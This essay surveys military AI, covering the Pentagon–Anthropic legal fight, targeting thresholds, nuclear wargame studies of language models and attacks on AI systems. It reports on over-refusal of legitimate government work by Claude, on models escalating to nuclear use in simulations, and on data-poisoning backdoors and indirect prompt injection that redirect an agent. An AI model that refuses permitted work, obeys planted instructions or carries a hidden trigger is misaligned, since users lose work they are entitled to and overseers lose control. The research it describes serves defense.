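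Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Arab News that AI obscures who is responsible for a mistake without changing who is, so people stop feeling responsible and become more willing to use force. The law would not fix this problem, and secrecy makes it worse. During the Iran war, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. The United States has not disclosed whether AI played any part, although the commander of the campaign has said that humans always make the final decision to shoot. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the strike is an example of the problem Schwarz describes.

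### The Pentagon and Anthropic: limits that a supplier sets

A soldier who refuses a criminal order makes that decision himself, at the time, whereas an AI model's refusal results from choices its developer made in training, long before the request and usually for every user. A supplier can also set limits in the contract. The Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have fought over both kinds of limit in 2026.

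American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, describes the dispute that followed over its military use. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded a clause permitting "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

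Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He said the limits were based on the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic also had moral reasons, saying that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose.

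The Pentagon holds that private companies should not constrain lawful military action. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors had raised no such concerns and would never hold "veto power" over his department. The government argued in court that uncertainty about the restrictions could disable military systems during operations, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with President Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but not that a supplier of critical systems should keep control over their lawful uses.

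Both sides can appeal to the way armies buy ordinary equipment. A rifle maker does not tell an army whom to shoot, which favors the Pentagon. But an aircraft maker does state a maximum load, and Anthropic's claim about reliability is similar. The ban on mass surveillance is harder to describe as an engineering limit. An air force can also choose to exceed a maximum load at its own risk, so the reliability argument is a stronger reason for the Pentagon to heed the warning than for the supplier to make the final decision.

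On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth's department relied on two laws.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The law at issue concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, but she found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. She noted that days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. She also found that the two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and had no access to Claude once the military had deployed it.

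On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon, two to one, under the other law, which also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training restrictions into Claude as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might use Claude's design to block tasks the military thought necessary, as the Associated Press reported in *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about hostile or deceptive acts, and that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked.

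There is limited evidence of Claude refusing government work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports further refusals in the appeal record, involving threat assessments and classified documents, but it is a partisan commentary that credits the majority opinion to the dissenting judge. None of these refusals concerned an autonomous weapon, but they show how a model's refusal differs from a soldier's. A commander can hear a soldier's reasons and overrule him on the spot, while a user whose legitimate request is refused by a model may have to wait for the supplier to change the model.

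Suppliers can also drop their limits, so the limits are a weak safeguard for anyone who wants fewer autonomous weapons. Erskine and Miller recount that in January 2024 OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses, though it kept one on weapons, and that in February 2025 Google deleted its pledge not to build weapons.

The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but it does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. Lin's ruling on the other law still stands. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported on November 18 that the government had urged the judges to refuse, and they had not yet decided.

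## Delegated judgment: machines that decide as well as act

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over lethal autonomous warfare because it gives a machine a choice that soldiers used to make. Delegated judgment means letting a machine choose what to do, as distinct from having it do the physical work. Armed forces delegated some choices to machines long before they had AI, so delegated judgment distinguishes AI from electricity less clearly than it may seem to.

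### Machines that chose targets before AI

A contact mine explodes when a hull strikes it, whether the ship is a battleship or a ferry. The sailor who lays it chooses the location, and the trigger determines when it explodes. By the Second World War, some mines sensed a ship's magnetism and counted the vessels that passed, so they could let minesweepers through and explode under a later ship.

Governments had recognized the danger by 1907, when they signed a convention at The Hague that forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the navy loses control of them. The rule limits how long a mine can select targets, but it does not improve how the mine selects them.

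In 1943 German submarines began to fire a torpedo that steered toward the sound of propellers. It could also home in on the submarine that fired it, so crews had orders to dive and keep silent after the launch. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes how officers on American warships with Aegis, a later missile defense system, write rules that tell the software to engage objects with a certain speed, altitude and heading. The navy calls these rules doctrine statements. A captain can switch on a rule under which the ship fires unless someone stops it.

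A person could state each of these machines' rules in a sentence, but often can't do that for a trained model. A model can also make choices unrelated to firing, such as which of 10,000 intercepted phone calls an analyst should hear. People delegated decisions to machines long before AI, but AI widens the range of choices they can delegate and leaves them less sure what they have delegated.

### Radio moved decisions between people

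Electricity also changed who made decisions in war. Ding and Dafoe's list of its military uses includes wireless telegraphy, which let a fleet coordinate its ships. When the US Navy began testing it in 1899, a captain out of sight of land interpreted his written orders as he thought best, because nobody could send him new ones. The historian Susan Douglas has described how officers resisted the equipment partly because it would let superiors ashore, who could not see the weather or the enemy, overrule a captain who could.

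The superior might decide badly, but he understood what he was ordering and was accountable for it under the same naval law as the captain. AI can move a decision to a machine, which cannot be held accountable, and this leads to disputes over who is responsible.

The captains' resistance to radio may be poor evidence that militaries will adopt AI slowly. Radio visibly took authority away from captains, while software that recommends targets leaves every officer's formal authority in place. An officer has less reason to resist software that submits targets for his approval, even if he almost never rejects one.

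### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into parts and ask which ones AI can do. Prediction means using available information to fill in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank. Judgment means deciding how much the possible outcomes matter. A model might estimate a 30 percent chance that the enemy has mined a road. Whether a convoy should take the road also depends on its cargo, since blood for a field hospital may justify a risk that mail does not.

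Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that AI will make people more important in war. Their argument is economic. When something becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, so by making prediction cheaper, AI should raise the value of good data and good judgment.

They expect automation to work best where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in much of logistics. Where the data are good but the goal is hard to specify, they expect people and machines to work together. They would leave strategy to people because it requires hard judgments and the data are poor, since wars are rare and enemies adapt. They also warn of "premature automation," in which the goal is clear but the data are too poor for the machine to pursue it well.

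Their argument shows that somebody has to supply the judgment, but not that anybody supplies it at the moment of attack or that the commander must be the one to supply it.

### How a threshold contains a judgment

Suppose software estimates the probability, *p*, that an approaching object is hostile. Let V be the value of stopping a real attack and C the cost of attacking something harmless. Shooting gains V with probability *p* and costs C with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it is worth shooting only when *p*V is greater than (1 − *p*)C. Rearranging gives the rule:

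*p* > C / (C + V)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to V. If the harm of a wrongful attack (C) is three times the value of stopping a real one (V), the threshold is 3/4, or 75 percent. If the value of stopping a real attack is a hundred times the harm of a wrongful one, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 percent.

Both ratios could be right for the same warship. Say that stopping a missile that would hit the ship is worth 100 units. Over an empty sea, a mistaken shot wastes only an interceptor, worth 1 unit, so the ship should fire at anything with more than about a 1 percent chance of being a missile. If it met a hundred objects with a 2 percent chance each, it would fire at all of them and be wrong about 98 times, wasting about 98 units and saving about 200.

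Under a busy air route, a mistaken shot might destroy an airliner. If the crew counts that loss as 300 units, the threshold rises to 75 percent. With the same prediction of 20 percent, the ship should fire over the empty sea but hold its fire under the air route.

So whoever sets the ratio has already made the judgment, perhaps months before the attack and far from it. That might be the officer who activates a doctrine statement, an official who writes the requirements for a drone, or an engineer who trains a model and penalizes it more for missing a tank than for mistaking a tractor for one. The engineer may think of that penalty as a technical setting. The ratio is then built into the model's parameters, and the commander who uses the model sees only the word "hostile" on a screen.

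Deciding the ratio in advance lets lawyers examine it and officers debate it away from combat, and the machine will apply it the same way at any hour. Rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may fire, already work like this. But the machine's ratio changes only if someone programmed it to, while a soldier can notice a situation that nobody imagined when writing the rule, such as a wedding party firing rifles into the air, and realize that a mistake would do more harm than the rule assumed.

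The formula also leaves out the option of waiting for more information, which is often the best one. And it assumes that *p* is accurate. If the software reports 80 percent when the true figure is 60, a weapon with a 75 percent threshold will attack a target that does not meet the threshold.

Military AI will still have broad effects when machines exercise delegated judgment. But delegated judgment complicates Horowitz's argument that the danger lies in the use, because people the user never meets now make some of the choices involved in that use. Unlike an officer switching on a searchlight, who knows what she has decided, an officer launching a drone may be carrying out someone else's decision about how many mistakes are acceptable.

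### What people add when they only approve

Many militaries respond to this worry by having a person formally make the decision. That helps only if the person sometimes disagrees with the machine when it is wrong, and automation bias makes that less likely.

Horowitz and Kahn's finding that people who know a little about AI overtrust it most comes from an experiment, published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. Some then received advice, attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answers. The researchers varied how competent the adviser was said to be and measured how much each participant knew about AI.

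People who knew least were slightly averse to the algorithm, and the overtrust leveled off among those who knew most. People's answers also depended on how hard the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

This is good news for armies that train their officers well, but the participants were members of the general public, and none were under missile attack. An officer knows more about aircraft than most of them did, but she may also have less time to decide and more to lose by overruling the system, since a superior can ask why she ignored a warning that proved true.

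Distrusting the machine can also be fatal. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system showed the plane climbing, as an airliner leaving an airport would, but crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported that it was descending toward them.

People most often cite Petrov's false alarm of 1983 as the case for keeping a human involved. As Arab News recounts, the Soviet system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for the launch of five missiles. Protocol required Petrov to pass on the alert as a confirmed strike, but he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. Thirty years later he told the BBC that nobody would have objected if he had reported it, and that "they were lucky it was me on shift that night."

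Arab News credits Petrov with preventing a nuclear strike, but no one can know that, because his superiors might also have doubted the report. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, Petrov mostly made a better prediction, which a better warning system might in principle have matched. But his judgment also mattered, because he was willing to risk dismissing a real attack rather than risk starting a war. Protocol required him to report the strike whatever he thought of it, so an officer who followed it would have been formally in the loop without contributing anything to the decision.

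### Target recommendations in Gaza and Iran

According to Arab News, Israeli forces in Gaza have reportedly used several machine-learning systems, including Habsora ("the Gospel") and Lavender, that draw on surveillance feeds, communications data and older databases. The systems propose targets and recommend munitions and times for strikes.

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* published an account of Lavender based on interviews with intelligence officers, who said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew that about 10 percent of the names were wrong. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 mistakes. The officers also said that the army let them kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each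 junior militant. The Israeli military disputed the account, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers are right, the allowance for civilian deaths worked much like the ratio of C to V. Someone senior had already decided what a mistake or a bystander was worth, and the officer at the screen had time to check only whether the target was male. People made the worst of these choices, including the allowance and the 20 seconds. The software produced a list so long that checking it carefully would have slowed the campaign, but the army could have accepted the delay.

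Evidence about the American campaign in Iran is thinner. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads it, confirmed that his forces use "a variety of advanced AI tools" on large volumes of data, but he didn't name them. He said the tools had cut processes that once took hours or days to seconds, and that people always make the final decision. Both can be true, but the value of his assurance depends on how people used to spend those hours. If clerks were copying coordinates from one system to another, no human judgment has been lost, but if officers were checking whether a building was still a barracks, people now exercise less judgment than they did, even though they still make the final decision.

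The United States has not said whether its forces used AI in the strike on the girls' school in Minab, so the strike supports neither side.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

AI may also help decide whether to fight at all. Erskine and Miller distinguish two ways this could happen. A state could automate its self-defense, so that a machine's response to a cyberattack or a hostile drone starts a war. Or leaders could decide themselves, using software that forecasts an enemy's actions. Contractors have reportedly tested such forecasts, including a tool for US special forces that predicted Taliban attacks.

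A language model does more than forecast. When asked what a president should do, it recommends an action, supplying both the prediction and the judgment without anyone having set a ratio. Researchers have tried to find out what judgments these models produce.

In an early test in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models from that period and earlier each control several invented countries. Most models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. Developers have since replaced those models, so the study is now mostly of historical interest.

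Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put newer models in a more elaborate game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. With a small probability, the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

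At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Threats of strategic strikes, which would hit the enemy's homeland, came up in 76 percent. Eight of the 30 options were concessions of some kind, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It happened three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the ladder.

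GPT-5.2 was the most changeable of the three. It rarely used nuclear weapons in games with no deadline and lost all of them against the other models, but in games with a deadline it used nuclear weapons every time and won three-quarters. Payne suggests that rewarding models in training for answers that people rate as harmless sets a high threshold for violence without forbidding it. He cannot confirm this from outside the company. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so he also cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from other features of those scenarios.

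Other features of the game may have encouraged escalation. Every game ended with a winner, some instructions included a warning that the player's opportunity might not come again, and one of the two leaders was written as risk-tolerant. The tournament had no human players for comparison, and a person trying to win a simulated war might also refuse to concede. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His results best support the conclusion that a model's restraint in one setting does not guarantee restraint in another.

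*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of decision with multiple-choice questions instead of a game. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, about half of them crises. They varied which country made the decision and asked eight models each version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

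The models recommended using a nuclear weapon in under 2 percent of their answers about crises and threatening to use one in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. A slightly later version of Claude than the one Payne used never recommended nuclear use.

Part of the gap between 2 percent and 95 percent comes from differences in what was counted. Payne counted whole games, each with about 31 separate choices. If every choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap must come from differences between the models and the tests, such as an opponent who strikes back. An AI military adviser that seems safe on any single question may therefore be less safe over a long crisis.

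The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The stakes don't change when the same question is repeated, so a model that changes its answer is not applying any fixed ratio, and nobody could have reviewed its judgment in advance. Some variation between different versions of a question is reasonable. Telling the model that the state's survival was at stake raised the rate of nuclear threats and use by up to eight percentage points, and a threat to survival does raise the value of stopping an attack. The rate was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and about 10 percent when it advised the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in strategy.

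Jensen and colleagues list serious limits. Their models could not negotiate, consult allies or ask for more information, and the study has no human answers to compare with the models'. In an earlier US–China war game, Max Lamparth and colleagues found in 2024 that language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. That game had no nuclear options, so it does not show how experts would have answered the nuclear questions.

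### What Trump and Xi agreed about human involvement

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed this in Lima in November 2024. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that both the White House statement and the Chinese government's summary included the point.

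Donald Trump and Xi may have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions generally. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes," where "SI," for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI. He also said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The first statement covers every military decision AI makes, but the second would not cover a small autonomous strike.

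The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article attributes this to Xi alone and does not mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. The understanding therefore rests on one American official's description, whereas both governments put the 2024 understanding in writing.

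Even a written version of Bessent's wording would leave most of the problem open, because the Israeli officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name and an engineer who sets a drone's threshold a year before the war would both count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must keep, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice. He also complained that nobody has worked out concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

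Xinhua reports that the two governments will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between them. That plan could define a major operation and specify how much time and information a person needs before her approval counts as a decision.

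## Deception and data poisoning

An officer who approves a machine's recommendation relies on what the machine reports, so an enemy can influence her decision by corrupting that report. Armed forces have attacked each other's electrical equipment for the same reason since 1904. Whether AI differs from electricity here depends on how the attacks work and whether the victim notices them.

### Jamming, decoys and spoofing

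Nobody can deceive a generator. The fair comparison is with electrical equipment that carries information, such as radio, radar and satellite navigation.

Jamming covers a signal with noise. Ding and Dafoe describe a 1904 case in which Russia jammed the radios of Japanese battleships. An operator who hears only noise knows that something is wrong, even if he cannot fix it.

Interception is harder to notice. At Tannenberg in 1914, the Russian army lacked the equipment and trained people to encrypt its messages, so the Germans knew its marching orders. The messages still got through, and the Russians could not tell from them that the enemy was listening.

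Decoys give sensors false signals. In July 1943, British bombers over Hamburg dropped strips of foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes. According to one estimate, based on American interrogations of German gun crews and radar scientists, Allied countermeasures of all kinds made German anti-aircraft fire 70 to 75 percent less effective.

Spoofing imitates a real signal. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from faint signals, and a spoofer transmits slightly stronger counterfeits that make it calculate the wrong position. In 2013 Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, and his students did this to a yacht in the Mediterranean with its captain's consent. Their signals made the yacht appear to drift, so the crew corrected its course. Each correction took the yacht further from its intended route, while the display showed it sailing straight.

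The yacht's crew made wrong decisions that looked normal to them, and no AI was involved. People who think AI is different therefore need a more precise argument than the one they often make, which is that jamming denies a function and is soon noticed, whereas an attack on AI can redirect a decision that still looks normal.

### How small changes add up

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misreads it. In one demonstration, researchers printed a plastic turtle with a pattern on its shell, and image-recognition software classified it as a rifle. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simple explanation of such errors in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014).

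Suppose a detector examines a gray photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, which is 10,000 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies each number by a weight that it learned in training and adds up the results. If the total, or score, is above zero, it reports a truck. An enemy darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by a small amount, ε, and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. The score falls by

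ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₀,₀₀₀|)

The formula uses absolute weights because every change pushes the score in the same direction. If the average absolute weight is 0.01, the weights add up to 100, so a change of 0.01 per pixel lowers the score by 1. A photograph that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the detector no longer reports a truck. Each pixel changes by less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, so no single pixel looks altered.

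Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel became lighter or darker, and all the weights were the same size, the score would typically move by only about 0.01. A detector can therefore pass tests with grainy pictures and bad light but still fail against an enemy who chooses the changes.

Modern detectors are many-layered networks, and they behave in more complicated ways than this. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether such networks act like the simple detector near a given picture. They did not, and the directions that fooled them were unusually non-linear. The example shows how tiny changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail. Another possible explanation is that models rely on patterns that predict the right label but mean nothing to the human eye. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues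 (2025) raise it in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of attacks for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

An enemy can do much of this without a copy of the model. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research organization RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) trained a small model to sort tiny pictures into ten kinds of object with 73 percent accuracy. Attackers who knew everything about the model cut its accuracy to 8 percent, which is worse than guessing. Attackers who had to collect their own data and guessed the model's design wrongly still cut the original model's accuracy to 18 percent by practicing on a substitute, so keeping the model secret gave it little protection.

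### From the laboratory to the battlefield

A 2019 report from the Belfer Center listed the military among the five areas that attacks on AI would affect most immediately. Zhang and colleagues, however, concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies.

In the experiment with small pictures, the attackers could change every pixel. In war, an enemy could do that only by breaking into the sensor's network, and someone with that access could do worse things than alter pictures. Without it, he has to change the object itself with paint, stickers or reflectors.

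To test this, the RAND team fixed printed patterns to a Jeep, drove it through high desert and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They had designed the patterns with full knowledge of the three detection models they were targeting. When they added the patterns to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. In the real video, the patterns made the models mistake the Jeep for two objects at about 100 feet. Above that height, the patterns stopped working because the camera could not capture them clearly. To fool a surveillance aircraft at 25,000 feet, an enemy might need a pattern the size of a football field, which is too large to hide something that moves.

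Video makes hiding harder still. If a pattern fooled the model in 99 percent of frames, and errors in successive frames were independent, the model would detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. But one pattern in the same light would probably fool the model for many frames in a row, so the gaps between detections could be much longer.

Two other RAND experiments showed that retraining can counter an attack and that a simple attack can do more damage than a sophisticated one. In simulated radar images, a reflector one foot wide on each vehicle cut a detector's score on a standard measure from 57 to 32 out of 100. After the researchers retrained the model on such images, the score rose to 56. In the other experiment, software identified speakers by voice with 82 percent accuracy. A sophisticated adversarial attack reduced this to 70 percent, but slightly lowering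 the recording's sampling rate, a change listeners could not hear, reduced it to 32 percent.

Criminals also seem to prefer simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial system that detects fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 pages that it marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that it had misread because of deliberate alterations. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the mathematical methods common in the research literature. Similarly, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that for an attacker who can get into the network, ordinary hacking of an AI system is often more practical than adversarial examples.

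The RAND study has two large gaps. It tested only attempts to hide things and left decoys for later work, although a decoy is easier to deploy because its owner wants the enemy to see it. It also assumed surveillance from a distance, whereas an attack drone comes close to its target.

### Decoys and visual guidance in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use image recognition partly because jamming and spoofing work so well. A drone that finds its target with a camera needs neither a radio link nor satellite navigation during its final approach. AI has therefore removed one weakness of these weapons but given the enemy a reason to try to fool the camera.

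A pattern like the one on the RAND Jeep might not be enough. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers the last 100 feet in about a second, so a pattern that starts to work at that distance may not save the target. With the same camera, a pattern would have to be about ten times as wide to work from 1,000 feet. The plastic sheeting around propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia avoids this problem by changing the outline of the whole object, but nobody has published a measurement of how well it works.

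Russia has laid car tires on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tires on a wing make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognize a plane. She did not cite any missile that had missed because of the tires.

The best evidence that decoys work comes from their use against human operators. In August 2022 *The Washington Post* reported, citing Ukrainian officials, that Russian drone operators had spotted wooden replicas of American rocket launchers and passed on their positions, and that the replicas had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Software doing the same job might be easier or harder to fool, and the answer can't be inferred from this episode.

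The enemy can also recover a drone's software from its wreckage, as happened with the Zaporizhzhia drone, whose memory was unencrypted. An army that recovers a working model can test sheeting, paint and decoys against it before the next attack, which puts that army close to the position of the attackers in RAND's full-knowledge experiment. The supplier can then retrain the model to resist these countermeasures, and the enemy can look for new ones.

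### Planting a fault in the training data

Data poisoning means corrupting a model by planting material in the data it learns from. The attacker does not have to alter anything on the battlefield and may have finished the work years earlier.

Vassilev and colleagues separate attacks on a model's availability, which make it worse at everything, from attacks on its integrity, which change only certain results. In an early availability attack, researchers wrote spam full of words common in legitimate mail, so the spam filter learned to block legitimate mail too. The owner of such a filter usually notices because its accuracy drops.

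A backdoor is an attack on integrity in which the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or mark. Researchers have made face-recognition systems misidentify people wearing certain sunglasses or earrings. Ordinary tests will probably miss a backdoor because the testers do not know what the trigger is.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025) reported that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned samples however much data a model is trained on. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent, which would make large models safer because they learn from more text. The research team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

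Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and trained each combination three times. One hundred documents did not implant the backdoor. With 250, every size of model learned it, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. A share of 0.1 percent would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length. One possible reason the same number worked at every size is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text.

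The behavior planted in the main experiment was harmless. The model produced gibberish when the trigger was present and wrote normally otherwise. Gibberish is easy to notice, so this was closer to jamming a model than to redirecting its decisions. Two smaller experiments came nearer to redirection. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and the model complied with such requests when the trigger was present. In both, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

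Souly and colleagues also found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor in the German-switching model. The rate depended on how they had planted the backdoor, and they could not explain the pattern. Their experiments do not show that 250 documents would be enough for a more complicated behavior, such as favoring one kind of target. They also assumed that the attacker's documents had reached the training data, but a real developer may filter some out.

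An army's risk from data poisoning depends on where its models come from. A general language model that it licenses will have been trained on the public web, where anyone can publish. A model that recognizes vehicles may be trained only on the army's own pictures, but an enemy still controls how its own vehicles look in those pictures.

An enemy can also train a system to treat a threat as normal. Vassilev and colleagues describe software that monitors an industrial plant for attacks and retrains on the plant's own data. An attacker who imitates a faulty sensor for long enough can make the software accept the readings that a later attack will produce. People can be misled in the same way. Before the war of October 1973, Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal, and Israeli officers came to treat troop movements there as routine.

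### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its user's request and any document it reads as one stream of text. It has learned to follow instructions, and nothing in its design firmly separates its user's instructions from those in the document. Someone who controls a document can therefore include text that the model treats as an order, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

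Vassilev and colleagues describe how a message from a stranger could lead an email assistant to forward private mail or send copies of the message to everyone in the address book. A headquarters might face a similar risk with an agent that summarizes captured papers and can also send messages or search classified files.

Armies have long planted false documents. In 1943 British intelligence left a corpse off the coast of Spain with forged letters suggesting that the Allies would invade Greece, when their real target was Sicily. The German officers who believed the letters were misled, but they still worked for Germany and would not have carried out an instruction they found in a British letter. An AI agent might follow an instruction in a planted document, using the permissions its owner had given it.

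The harm from such an attack depends mostly on what the model is permitted to do. If it can only write a summary, the worst result is a bad summary, which an analyst can check against the original. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that existing defenses did not fully protect against these attacks. They suggested that designers assume such attacks will happen whenever a model handles untrusted material. One approach is to let one model read the material and a different model act.

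### Defenses and what they cost

The defenses against altered inputs that have held up best all have drawbacks. Adversarial training adds altered pictures with the correct labels to the training data. The model learns to resist similar alterations but usually becomes less accurate on ordinary pictures. Randomized smoothing has the model classify many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and uses the most common answer. This can guarantee that alterations below a certain size won't change the answer, but only for some pictures. Engineers can also try to prove mathematically that no small change will alter the result, but this takes too much computing for large models.

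Many other defenses have failed. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that defeated 13 published defenses and another that got past 10 methods of detecting altered inputs. Detecting an altered input is about as hard as classifying it correctly.

RAND's own attempts at defense show the same trade-offs. Scrambling the pixels before the model received them made attacks much less effective but reduced the model's accuracy by 20 percent. RAND also tried dividing the training data among three models, so that the owner could replace one if an enemy stole it. Each learned from less data and, under attack, was right only 10 to 12 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all the data.

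Zhang and colleagues put more hope in combining sensors, since a printed pattern that fools a camera does nothing to radar. But several sensors can fail at once. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Two of the car's three kinds of sensor had not correctly detected her, so a majority vote among them would also have failed. Vassilev and colleagues note that training a single model on several kinds of data does not automatically make it harder to fool, and that researchers have attacked several kinds of data at once.

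The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded a program called GARD, which began work in 2020 and looked for defenses that would hold against broad classes of attack. In 2025 DARPA announced SABER, which is meant to build a team that attacks the military's own battlefield AI to find out how vulnerable it is. Ordinary computer security still matters at least as much. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defense the first line against many, and probably most, attacks of this kind. It also warns that testers cannot check every possible weakness.

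### Where the parallel with spoofing ends

The yacht's receiver calculated correctly from a false signal. An adversarial example on the battlefield, such as a painted truck, instead causes a system to miscalculate from a genuine signal, since the light really came from the truck. Encryption lets military receivers reject most counterfeit satellite signals, but it can't be applied to light reflected from a truck.

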